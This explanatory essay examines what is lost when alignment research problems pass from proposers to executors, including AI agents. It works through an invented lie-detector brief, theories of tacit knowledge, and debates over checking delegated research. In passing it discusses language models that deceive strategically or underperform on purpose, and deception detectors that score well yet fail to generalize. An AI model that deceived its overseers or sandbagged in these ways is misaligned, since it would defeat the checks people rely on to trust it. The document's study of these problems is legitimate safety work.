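# What understanding is lost when alignment research problems are handed to others to solve

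## How alignment problems come to be solved by people who did not pose them

Alignment research studies how to build and deploy AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives roughly this definition in its February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on more capable ones, so researchers have to prepare for systems they cannot yet test.

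Many people who do alignment research work on a question that someone else thought of, partly wrote down and passed on. The *proposer* is the person or group that conceived a research problem. The *executor* is the person, group or AI agent that works on a problem someone else conceived. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that plans, runs code and acts over many steps with little human input. The *handoff* is the transfer of the problem from proposer to executor, and the *brief* is everything the proposer explicitly gives the executor: text, code, data and measures of success.

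*Problem framing* means deciding what the problem is, which cases count, and what would count as a solution. The proposer has usually done most of this before the executor arrives. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person knows and uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The brief therefore contains none of it, though an executor who works beside the proposer for long enough may pick some of it up.

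### Who hands problems to whom, and why

Fellowships keep the person who poses a problem in closest contact with the person who solves it. MATS (2026), a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, offers ten weeks with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and pays $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. The Anthropic mentors begin by pitching projects, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows try some out for about a week. From the second week, each fellow has a project and meets weekly with its primary mentor, who is the person who pitched it. Other MATS mentors differ in how much of the framing they leave to fellows. Those who run a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while one biosecurity mentor lets fellows scope the whole project, subject to agreement.

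Funders work at a greater distance from the researchers and hand off only part of the problem, since they define the area but leave applicants to define the project. *Request for Proposals* (2025), from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas and encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about them". Its companion guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) shows how much a careful brief can include. It lists about a hundred example projects and gives the motivation for each area, earlier papers and rules on what qualifies. For example, applicants studying misbehaving models must look for inputs on which a model competently pursues a bad goal, not inputs on which it merely makes mistakes. UK AISI chose its 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science,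 and helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans.

A prize sponsor tends to settle everything except the method. For Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest in detecting lies told by language models, the organisers set the definition of a lie, the test data and the ranking score, and put up $50,000. Contractors work to a buyer's specification. Laboratories seldom publish their contractors' terms, but Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), the call that commissioned data for the contest, is public. It offered $10,000 on acceptance and another $15,000 for data that met a specification both sides had agreed on. Most recently, in 2026, researchers began handing whole alignment problems to AI agents.

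Alignment researchers hand problems to others mostly because there are more problems than people to work on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that they have far more promising directions than researchers, and that time spent on well-specified problems leaves less for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment. The alignment team at UK AISI thinks the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field has now.

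Cost is another reason to hand problems to others, especially to machines. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI agent at about $4 an hour and that of the human researchers they hired at $150. The $4 covers only the fee for running the language model. Wen and colleagues also include the computing for experiments and put the total at about $22, still well below $150.

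Sometimes the person who poses a problem lacks the skill to solve it, or does not know who has that skill. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists its open questions by academic discipline, so that an economist or a complexity theorist can go straight to the relevant part. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) recommends prizes when the sponsor knows the target but cannot predict who will reach it.

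UK AISI's alignment team also holds that handing off problems need not lose much understanding. It plans to take a proposed way of training safe systems, write out the argument that it would work, and turn the gaps in that argument into separate problems for outside specialists. The team says most of the problems it has found so far make sense without the full argument. In the same post, though, it says that dependencies between areas of alignment research are hard to spot, and that the most useful thing to work on depends on what others are doing. An outsider working on one problem is therefore badly placed to notice when it no longer matters. The team bases both claims on experience and has not measured either.

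### One page asking for a lie detector

An invented example makes it easier to see what might go missing. A senior researcher wants a detector of lying in a language model and has no time to build one. She writes a page for someone she has never met. In substance it runs:

> Build a program that reads a conversation with a language model and gives the model's last reply a higher score the more likely it is to be a lie. A lie is a statement the model believes to be false. The 5,000 attached conversations are each labeled "lie" or "honest". Aim for an AUROC of at least 0.9 on a separate set of 1,000. You have four weeks.

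AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The page is realistic, since the organisers of Aletheia's Quest used the same definition of a lie and eventually the same metric.

She knows much more than she wrote. She worries about a model that misleads its overseers to get something, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. She would not count a model as deceptive if it gives wrong answers by reflex, such as one trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. She is unsure about a model playing a dishonest character on request. She would count a reply that misleads without containing a false sentence. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*,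 wants developers to include this kind of deception when they train detectors.

She also has doubts about her own labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had a stronger model review theirs with full information, and about a quarter changed. Training a model to say false things doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing test models often don't hold that opposite belief, which makes earlier results on detectors, good and bad, hard to interpret. She distrusts a high score until she has tried the detector on a new kind of lie, and she has a feel for which quick check will rule out a bad idea. She could list perhaps half of such habits if asked.

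*Lost context* is the facts, failed attempts and background that the proposer had and the executor lacks. Suppose that most of the lies in the 5,000 conversations came from one model and most of the honest replies from another, and the proposer knew this but forgot to mention it. The executor's detector reaches 0.95 by picking up which model wrote the reply. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found something similar in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, which tested detectors on models that underperform on purpose. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed different models, but 2% when a control removed the differences between models. In the invented case, one sentence about where the replies came from would have saved the executor a month. Lost context typically shows up in a result as an avoidable error or an old dead end, and supplying the missing fact fixes the problem.

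With a *misread goal*, the executor solves a problem that fits the brief but is not the one the proposer meant. Here the executor might notice that most lies in the data are false statements about the world, and build a fact-checker. It would score above 0.9, but the proposer could not use it, because the model she fears will have information that any fact-checker would lack.

The contest produced a detector much like this. A team from EleutherAI (2026), a research group that entered Aletheia's Quest, had a second model answer the user's question itself, break the suspect's reply into separate claims, and judge whether any of them was false or misleading. This scored 0.926 on average and led its ranking for most of the month. The team wondered how far this was lie detection, since a model could hold a belief that never appears in its text. In a follow-up test, they took 120 trivia questions,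 half of which the suspect model could answer, and paired each with the same reply, that it did not know the answer. Judge models still distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge as a guide to the suspect's. A strong fact-checker helps answer one of the organisers' questions, which was how much access to a model's internals adds to reading its text. The researcher in the example would still consider it a failure, despite its score.

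*Diluted judgment* is harder to see. The executor knows the facts and understands the aim, but makes worse choices than the proposer would about what to try, what to trust and when to stop. Suppose the detector reaches 0.95 in the first week, and the executor then spends three weeks pushing it to 0.97. Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest what that executor would miss. Their detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on but 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, hardly better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. Anyone who had stopped at the first number would have announced a success. Hopkins and Khullar, who were fellows working with two Anthropic researchers, went on to test the other types, so junior executors can exercise this kind of judgment, at least with experienced people close by.

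Any of these losses could produce the same disappointing detector. One way to find the cause is to supply what was missing and let the executor try again. If a note about the two models is enough to fix the work, the executor lacked context. If it takes a conversation about what the detector is for, the executor had misunderstood the goal. An executor who has had both and still optimizes the wrong metric lacks judgment, and a longer problem description will probably not help.

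Some failures come from flaws in the problem itself, and the proposer would have failed in the same way. EleutherAI's team complained that the contest's definition of a lie covers a reply in which the model announces that it will give a deceptive answer and then gives one, which deceives nobody. The team also found that a baseline method supplied by the organisers already scored 0.961 on one of the two practice datasets, leaving little to improve. A handoff can also help, because the solver may not share the proposer's expectations. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail.

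### The comparison that would settle the matter

An experiment could measure that loss by giving the same problem to its proposer and to a stranger who has only the brief. The two would need similar skill, the same time and the same computing resources. Judges who did not know who produced each result would then assess both results, using the score named in the brief and, separately, how well each result served the proposer's purpose. The second assessment is essential because the fact-checker above does very well on the first. The experiment would need to cover many problems, since luck could explain the difference between a single pair of results. Another group of strangers, each allowed an hour a week with the proposer, would show how much conversation reduces the loss.

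Few studies make this comparison, partly because it requires funding the same work twice. Proposers also tend to pick problems that suit them, so it is hard to find someone else equally skilled at the same problem. People may also work harder on their own ideas, which would skew the results. Existing fellowship records do not fill the gap. Anthropic, for example, lists past projects with the names of the fellows and their mentors, but does not specify who conceived each idea.

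Two of the studies with AI agents each include part of a comparison between a proposer's attempt at a problem and someone else's. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, two of the researchers who set the problem spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a scale where 1 is the ideal. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Few studies include both attempts, but the agents worked 800 hours in total, and the comparison relied on the score defined in the brief. Chen and colleagues collected 30 written ideas from 28 experienced researchers and implemented them without letting the researchers revise anything. Their study has no attempts by the researchers at their own ideas.

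The other sources are less direct. They include theories of why written instructions leave things out, and arguments among alignment researchers over whether people can delegate work they do not understand. Outside AI, they include case studies of laboratories trying to repeat one another's work, experiments in which people carried out other people's research ideas, and records of contract research and technology transfer. Closer to alignment, some organisations and funders choose the problem before choosing who will solve it, and for some alignment problems the framing turned out to be the hard part. The most recent evidence comes from researchers giving AI agents a problem with a score attached, an open question, or a paper with parts missing.

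## Theories of why a written brief leaves things out

The researcher who wanted a lie detector could have written ten pages instead of one, but how much the extra nine pages would have helped depends on why she left things out. She may have been short of time, or unable to tell which of the many things she knew would matter, or some of what she knew may have been impossible to convey in a document. Since the 1950s, philosophers, sociologists, computer scientists and economists have argued for one or another of these explanations. They did not have alignment research in mind, but the explanations matter for any handoff and suggest different remedies.

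### Recognising a good problem

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". He often began his discussions of it with skills. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he remarks that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but this does not mean he can tell anyone how he keeps his balance.

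Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells his example of a carpenter driving in a nail, who watches the nail and has only a background awareness of the hammer. People can describe what they attend to, but they may be unable to describe at all what they rely on while attending to something else. Polanyi adds that if they turn their full attention to what they were relying on, it loses the meaning it had for the task.

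Polanyi thought that research depends on knowledge that scientists cannot state. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) wrote that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and no firm rules settle whether a proposed solution is right. Simpson (2026), in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, points out that Polanyi chose a scientist seeing and pursuing a problem as his striking concrete example of an experience that explicit theory cannot fully capture. Polanyi's argument starts from a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. Searching for a solution seems absurd, because a person who already knows what she is looking for has nothing left to solve, and a person who doesn't know cannot expect to recognize it. Since scientists do find solutions, Polanyi concluded that they must already know something about the undiscovered thing that they cannot put into words.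 They use this knowledge to choose the problem, to sense that they are getting closer, and to guess what the discovery will lead to.

Polanyi's argument works better for some problems than for others. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing. One way to resolve it is to write a test in advance. Someone solving an equation can describe the number she wants and check any candidate before she knows the answer. Polanyi's argument still holds for problems where nobody can write such a test, such as the lie detector. The brief does set an AUROC target, but a detector that only checks facts can meet it.

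If Polanyi is right, the proposer can hand over her question but not her sense of why it is promising or of what progress on it would feel like. Her judgment is therefore diluted, and the executor persists with dead ends and drops good leads more often than she would. A longer brief helps only up to a point, because in Polanyi's view words, formulas and graphs mean nothing without the reader's tacit knowledge. An executor with a different background will read even a very full brief differently. Polanyi's remedy for skills was apprenticeship, because an art nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice" (*Personal Knowledge*).

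Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied laboratories trying to copy one another's lasers, thought the word "tacit" covered knowledge that goes unsaid for quite different reasons. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three such reasons.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't. They may be keeping it secret, assume the other person already knows it, or not realize that it matters. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) quotes a scientist whom Collins interviewed about copying a gravity-wave detector. The scientist imagined a builder who forgets to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*, a detail that turns out to be critical. In machine learning, the equivalent might be a setting in the data-loading code that silently drops very long documents. The setting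 keeps the team's training runs stable, but nobody on the team thinks of it as part of the method. An executor who isn't told about it lacks context that one sentence would supply.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider can't use the equations while riding. Machine-learning research requires little physical skill, but researchers do learn to recognize patterns by sight. Someone who has watched several hundred training runs may see from the shape of a curve that a run is about to fail, without being able to give a rule for it. The executor has to learn this by looking at many curves.

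*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group changes. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which takes a feel for how drivers in that city behave. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher knows which comparison a skeptical colleague would demand this year and which benchmarks people have stopped trusting without saying so. People learn this by spending time with others in the field, and Collins saw no way to build a machine that could do the same. Researchers have since used his three kinds of tacit knowledge to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce papers.

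Collins's division into three kinds matters for handoffs because careful questioning of the proposer would bring out much of the relational kind but hardly any of the other two.

### A compiler passed to a second team

*Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, describes a software handoff in which the first team wrote nearly everything down. Group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. Group B had to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same programming language, on a different computer, and decided to build on A's work. Under a contract between them, B received the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

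B drafted its additions and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked features of the existing design that would have done the job, even though the documentation discussed them at length. B had instead added patches that destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of A saw the problem immediately and proposed simple solutions that fitted the design, and B completed its compiler with their help. Other programmers in B's organization later took it over without any contact with A. About ten years later, a member of A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

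B already had the relevant information, which makes this case awkward for anyone who trusts in better documents. Naur concluded that B lacked the *theory* of the program, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person has a theory in this sense if she can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with, what the program rightly ignores, and why each piece is the way it is. When someone wants a change, she can also see how it resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this last ability to rules. A physics student who has only learned that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't yet have Newton's theory, because she must also recognize that it applies to a pendulum and to a planet. People see such similarities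 the way they recognize faces or tunes, without criteria they could list.

A research problem has a theory in much the same sense. The person who proposed the lie detector can decide whether the problem covers a case she never thought of, such as a model that announces it will deceive and then does so. The executor has only the written definition. On Naur's account, this kind of loss may stay hidden for a long time. He calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even though it may still run and produce useful results. People notice the loss only when they need to change the program and nobody can do so intelligently. An executor may likewise make good progress until the first surprise, and only then misread the goal.

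Naur's remedy is for newcomers to work closely with people who have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher. The compiler case suggests that less contact might be enough, since A kept B on course by reviewing its designs. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone, but he also says, less strictly, that the attempt is costly and may produce a theory different from the original. He prefers to discard the old program and let the new team solve the problem from scratch, which he expects to cost no more. This is an argument for alignment funders to name an area and let applicants define the project, since an executor who builds her own understanding may do better than one who tries to reconstruct someone else's.

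Naur's cases are limited evidence for this view because they come from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs, and he doesn't count the handoffs that went well on documents alone. He also ran no controlled experiments to support his view, though he criticizes advocates of programming methods for not running them.

### What it costs to move knowledge

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, focuses on what it costs to move knowledge rather than whether anyone could put it into words. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same fact can therefore be sticky for one recipient and not for another. Tacit information is only one kind of sticky information, he notes in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*. Information can also be sticky because there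 is a lot of it, the recipient lacks the background to use it, or the owner charges for it. Von Hippel cites a study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects that moved a technology between countries, in which passing on the know-how took between 2% and 59% of the budget, and 19% on average.

For handoffs, the most useful part of this theory is its explanation of why proposers leave out facts that would have been easy to write down. Marcie Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked two or three hours' drive from the factories. On average, diagnosis of a fault moved between factory and laboratory about twice, and in some cases seven times. Any single fact the engineers needed would have been easy to send, but nobody knew which facts they needed until someone had started investigating on site, and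 sending everything would have meant describing the whole factory. The proposer of the lie detector is in the same position. She could have said in one sentence that the lies and the honest replies came from different models, but that was one of perhaps a thousand things she knew about the data.

Von Hippel expects people to deal with sticky information in several ways. They may move the work to where the information is, for instance by bringing a research problem's executor into the proposer's laboratory. They may pass the work back and forth. A Danish bakery developing a frozen cake for a British supermarket chain sent over five successive versions in three months, because the chain knew what the cake was for and the bakery knew how to make it. They may also work to make the information less sticky, for instance by writing it up or building it into software. Makers of custom computer chips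 did this when they gave customers design software with the factory's limits built in. The effort was worthwhile because every customer needed the same information. By that logic, a prize sponsor who expects fifty entrants has good reason to write a thorough brief, while a mentor with one fellow may do better to explain the problem in person.

They may instead divide the problem so that each part needs knowledge from only one place. *Task Partitioning* (von Hippel, 1990) compares two ways of dividing an airplane's design between two firms. If one designs the body and the other the engine, they can work largely independently. If one designs the front half of both and the other the back half, nearly every decision by either firm forces changes on the other. Von Hippel measures this dependence by the probability that work on one task will require new problem-solving in the other. When that probability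 is low, a handoff takes almost no extra effort. For example, a request that software work with a certain printer needs no discussion, as long as meeting it doesn't spoil anything else.

Handing work over can speed it up. Von Hippel cites a car industry study estimating that a new model would take eight months longer to develop if the carmaker took back another 20% of the engineering from its suppliers. He suspects that the effect depends on the part. A supplier can design an alternator on its own, but the plastic ducts that carry air to the cabin have to fit around everything else in the car.

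This is the reasoning behind UK AISI's plan to turn the gaps in a safety argument into separate problems for outsiders. The plan's weak point, as the team itself mentions, is that dependencies in alignment research are hard to spot. Von Hippel thinks experienced engineers can predict most dependencies in routine projects, such as the next model of a car. For very new kinds of project, he recommends dividing the work as it goes along, which rules out writing all the briefs at the start. He offers this as a proposal and suggests testing it by dividing the same project in different ways and comparing the results.

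### Requirements that appear during the work

Von Hippel writes mostly about knowledge that somebody already has when the work begins. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, described problems for which some of the knowledge does not exist yet. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what a problem would need to count as well structured. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, everything in between, the possible moves, and whatever she may learn on the way. If the problem involves acting on the world, she must also represent accurately what each action does. All this must take only a practical amount of computation and search.

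Hardly any real problem is well structured. Even chess isn't in practice, because no player can compute the best move. A chess program maximizes an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may not win the game. Simon concluded that problems start out ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Writing a brief is one way of doing this, and a target in the brief, such as an AUROC of 0.9, stands in for the real goal as the approximate score does in chess.

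Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives a family size and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Further discussion still leaves the goals incomplete, and the architect recalls the rest from memory as the work proceeds. She doesn't recall that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below outside until she gets to the heating. At any moment she is working on a fairly well-structured problem, but the problem keeps changing. Simon adds that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client should expect to supply the requirements.

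So even a proposer with unlimited time and perfect self-knowledge could not write a complete brief, because she would have discovered some of the requirements only by doing the work. After the handoff, the executor supplies them from memory, and someone who has spent years on fact-checking will think of requirements that suit a fact-checker. The executor may then misread the goal in a way that neither of them could have prevented at the start, but can also improve on the proposer's idea in the same way. Simon also warns that a solver working on one piece at a time may forget a requirement she had satisfied earlier and violate it without noticing.

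Simon didn't think this made ill-structured problems unsuitable to hand over. His second example, from an account by Sir Oswyn Murray, is the design of a British battleship, which involved some fourteen departments. Each received a fairly well-structured piece, and when the pieces conflicted, as they generally did, the departments met and compromised. Simon also saw no reason why a computer program with enough memory couldn't solve such problems by the methods that programs already used. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed four decades of later research and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all problems, though differently as problems become less structured. Simon's view implies that it is better to choose executors whose training resembles the proposer's, and to meet during the project rather than write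 a longer document before it.

### Perhaps nobody paid to write it down

Some economists suspect that much of the talk of tacit knowledge is an excuse for not writing things down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) divide knowledge into what people have put into words, what they could put into words but haven't, and what nobody can. According to Kimble, they set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and argue that researchers keep mistaking the second kind for the third.

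Cowan and colleagues think that many well-known studies of tacit knowledge went wrong by overlooking what they call a displaced codebook. A codebook is whatever people need to interpret a message, such as a manual or an agreed set of terms. Scientists in an established field may know theirs so well that they never open it, and a visitor who sees them working without documents will credit them with deep tacit skill. If a brief leaves out a codebook of this kind, the proposer only has to attach a document that her group has stopped mentioning. Where no codebook exists, Cowan and colleagues think that whether to write one depends on the costs and benefits. The costs can be high in a new field, where people must first agree on terms and then keep revising them. Alignment research is such a field, so its thin briefs may be rational.

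Other work supports their suspicion. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, found eight different uses of the term in empirical studies, some of which covered things people knew explicitly. One of Polanyi's own examples was that we recognize a face among a thousand without being able to say how. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, points out that police can nevertheless get a likeness from a witness by having her choose among pictures of noses and mouths. Polanyi knew of this method and answered, correctly, that the witness still can't say how she matches the picture to her memory, but the police get a likeness anyway. Similarly, a proposer who can't define the lies she cares about could label fifty examples.

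Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) wrote the main reply to Cowan and colleagues, *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They object that Cowan and colleagues fail to separate knowledge about the world from skill. A proposer can state that two models produced the data, but if she writes down how she tells a suspicious result from a sound one, the reader still lacks the skill. They also argue that most useful knowledge mixes the two and loses some of its character when written down, so writing it down is not always progress. Kimble adds Paul Duguid's objection that a reader needs a codebook to understand the message and may need another to understand the codebook, so at some point she has to rely on something she already knows. Kimble also recalls that Xerox's early knowledge-management efforts recorded how the company thought its people did their work and ignored what they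 had learned in practice, which later proved vital.

The replies show that no brief can be complete, but Cowan and colleagues can accept that. Neither side measured how much of the usual loss comes from things the proposer could have written down, which is what matters for a handoff. This would not be hard to test by having proposers spend another two days on each brief. The economists would be mostly right about research problems if the executors' results improved a great deal, and Polanyi and Naur would be if the results barely changed. The answer probably differs between the three losses, since a missing fact is much easier to write down than a sense of when to stop.

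| Account | What the executor lacks | Resulting loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | A sense of why the problem is good and whether work on it is getting closer | Diluted judgment | Joint work, as in an apprenticeship |
| Collins, relational | Facts nobody thought to mention | Lost context | Better documents, after questioning the proposer |
| Collins, somatic | A trained eye | Diluted judgment | None the proposer can hand over; the executor must practice |
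| Collins, collective | The field's current sense of what counts | Misread goal, diluted judgment | Moving people into the group |
| Naur | The ability to handle cases the documents do not cover | Misread goal, often noticed late | Joint work, or a fresh start by the executor |
| von Hippel | Facts whose importance emerges only during the work | Lost context | Moving people, joint work or better documents, whichever is cheapest; none if the task stands alone |
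| Simon | Requirements the proposer would have thought of along the way | Misread goal | Joint work at intervals |
| Cowan and colleagues | Things nobody paid to write down | Mostly lost context | Better documents where they repay the cost, otherwise none |

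## Arguments over whether one can delegate alignment research one does not understand

Every account in the table assumes that the proposer understands more than she writes down. In alignment research, she may not understand the problem well herself. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably safe when it is far more capable than its makers, so she can't describe in detail what she wants or be sure she would recognize it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such a handoff can work, even when the executor, human or AI, is honestly trying to help.

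### The client as the bottleneck

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in March 2023 that when someone outsources alignment research, the main obstacle is that client's own ignorance. For example, a funder who has never trained a language model might commission the lie detector.

Someone who delegates alignment research she doesn't understand has to say what she needs, but she can't. For example, she might ask for a program that catches AI systems lying without saying whether a model playing a dishonest character counts, because she has never thought of that case.

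She also has to choose between the results. One team's detector scores 0.95 on the types of lie it was trained on but does badly on others, while a second team's scores 0.85 on every type. She picks the detector that scored 0.95, and both teams learn that a higher score is the way to win her next contract.

Talking to the teams may not help a researcher who has delegated a problem to them, because both sides can wrongly believe that they understood each other. For example, a team might ask her whether a lie is a statement the model believes to be false, and she says yes. She is thinking of a person who knows the truth and hides it, while the team takes the model's belief to be whatever answer it gives when asked the same question in a neutral setting.

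If Wentworth is right, a more talented team or a larger budget will do little for a proposer who does not understand the problem, because her own lack of understanding is the limit. Having the executor work beside her, as Polanyi and Naur recommended, will not help much either, because she has no understanding to pass on.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) restates the argument using household goods. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at an awkward angle for hours, but the soreness comes too late for the buyer to easily trace it to them. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment work outsourced to AI to go wrong in the same way. He puts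 a significant probability on outsourcing most of it successfully, but doesn't expect that to be the usual outcome.

### Hiring proven geniuses

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already made a related claim about people. He wrote that nobody can pay "legible geniuses from other fields" $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argued that such people earned their reputations in fields where results come quickly and are plainly right or wrong, and that they may do less well without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would their funders, unless Yudkowsky evaluated everything.

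He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading stand a better chance than a random person. He also has slightly more hope for a scheme that separates promising large rewards to anyone who turns out to have done good work from paying people in advance because they seem likely to do it. But someone would still have to recognize the good work in order to reward it, and he denies in the same essay that the field can do this.

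The essay names no geniuses who tried and failed, so its claim rests on its reasoning. The claim is also hard to test, because if alignment researchers can't recognize progress, their verdict on a newcomer's work is weak evidence whether it is good or bad. Problems that end in a proof or a clear measurement don't depend on that verdict, and prize contests have drawn outsiders to a few of them. Yudkowsky could answer that those were never the hard problems. UK AISI is acting on the opposite view when it sorts its open questions by discipline so that economists and complexity theorists can work on them.

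### Checking is often easier than doing

People often successfully delegate work they can't do themselves. Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI and later co-wrote Wen and colleagues' study, gave this as a main reason for his optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike also gives an exception that fits Wentworth's argument. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to check what is in them, and low-quality products often flood that market.

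Leike also appeals to computer science. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. Finding a route through fifty cities that is shorter than some limit may take a very long time, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that for many of these problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one. But a comment under Wentworth's post points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody can write a similar test to determine which refrigerator would best serve a person's long-term values.

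For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where two committees judged the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews together take about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. But NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees deciding at random would already agree about 62% of the time. At 77% agreement, each committee would have rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The reviewers were detecting something real, but a proposer who relied on one such panel would often be misled about good work.

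Alignment researchers do about as well on proposals in their own field. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, each labeled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. A human researcher agrees with the label an estimated 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Anthropic deliberately looked for cases on which people agree, so agreement on an arbitrary pair is probably lower. The benchmark also measures only whether researchers agree, and they could all be wrong.

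Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that checking work is easy with the claim that checking it is easier than doing it. One commenter who shares the optimists' view told Wentworth that they claim only the second, while his examples count against the first. By this reasoning, a refrigerator's hidden flaws are a reason not to buy it only if the buyer could more easily have built a better one. Wentworth replied that a single property can block delegation entirely if people's survival depends on a system having it and nobody can verify that it does.

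I think both points hold, for different purposes.

Delegating research can speed it up whenever the work takes less effort to check than to redo, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system needs the checking to be reliable, however much effort it saves. A commenter on a later post about AI researchers made much the same distinction between speeding up alignment work, which limited AI agents could do, and deferring to those agents entirely.

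Help with checking makes it easier to judge research one doesn't understand, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws in a text when a language model wrote critiques of it. A reviewer can often confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, but to conclude that none remain, she has to trust that the search was thorough.

### Which alignment research can be checked

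How well people can check alignment research depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts it by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. The lie detector with its AUROC target is an example. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what its result means, but can settle many disputes with another experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating both kinds, because physicists and biologists have a good record of telling good work from bad. Formal methods also help, since mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

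He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Examples include working out how a future system might go wrong and choosing an overall strategy for making it safe. Philosophers and futurists also do this kind of work, and their disagreements tend to last. Some conceptual questions become testable later, as several ideas about deceptive AI have, but a proposer may need the answer before then.

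Carlsmith proposes delegating the experimental work first and using a great deal of it to improve the checking of everything else. He is cautiously optimistic that this can produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best people, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He admits that some conceptual work will always remain, because someone must still combine the experimental results into a judgment about risk.

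Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, identifies a similar bottleneck. Africa writes that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, while people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide whether the precise version captures the original concern. In March 2026, Africa doubted that this would change within 18 months. If Africa is right, the proposer's job becomes more important as executors improve.

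### Judging the researcher instead of the research

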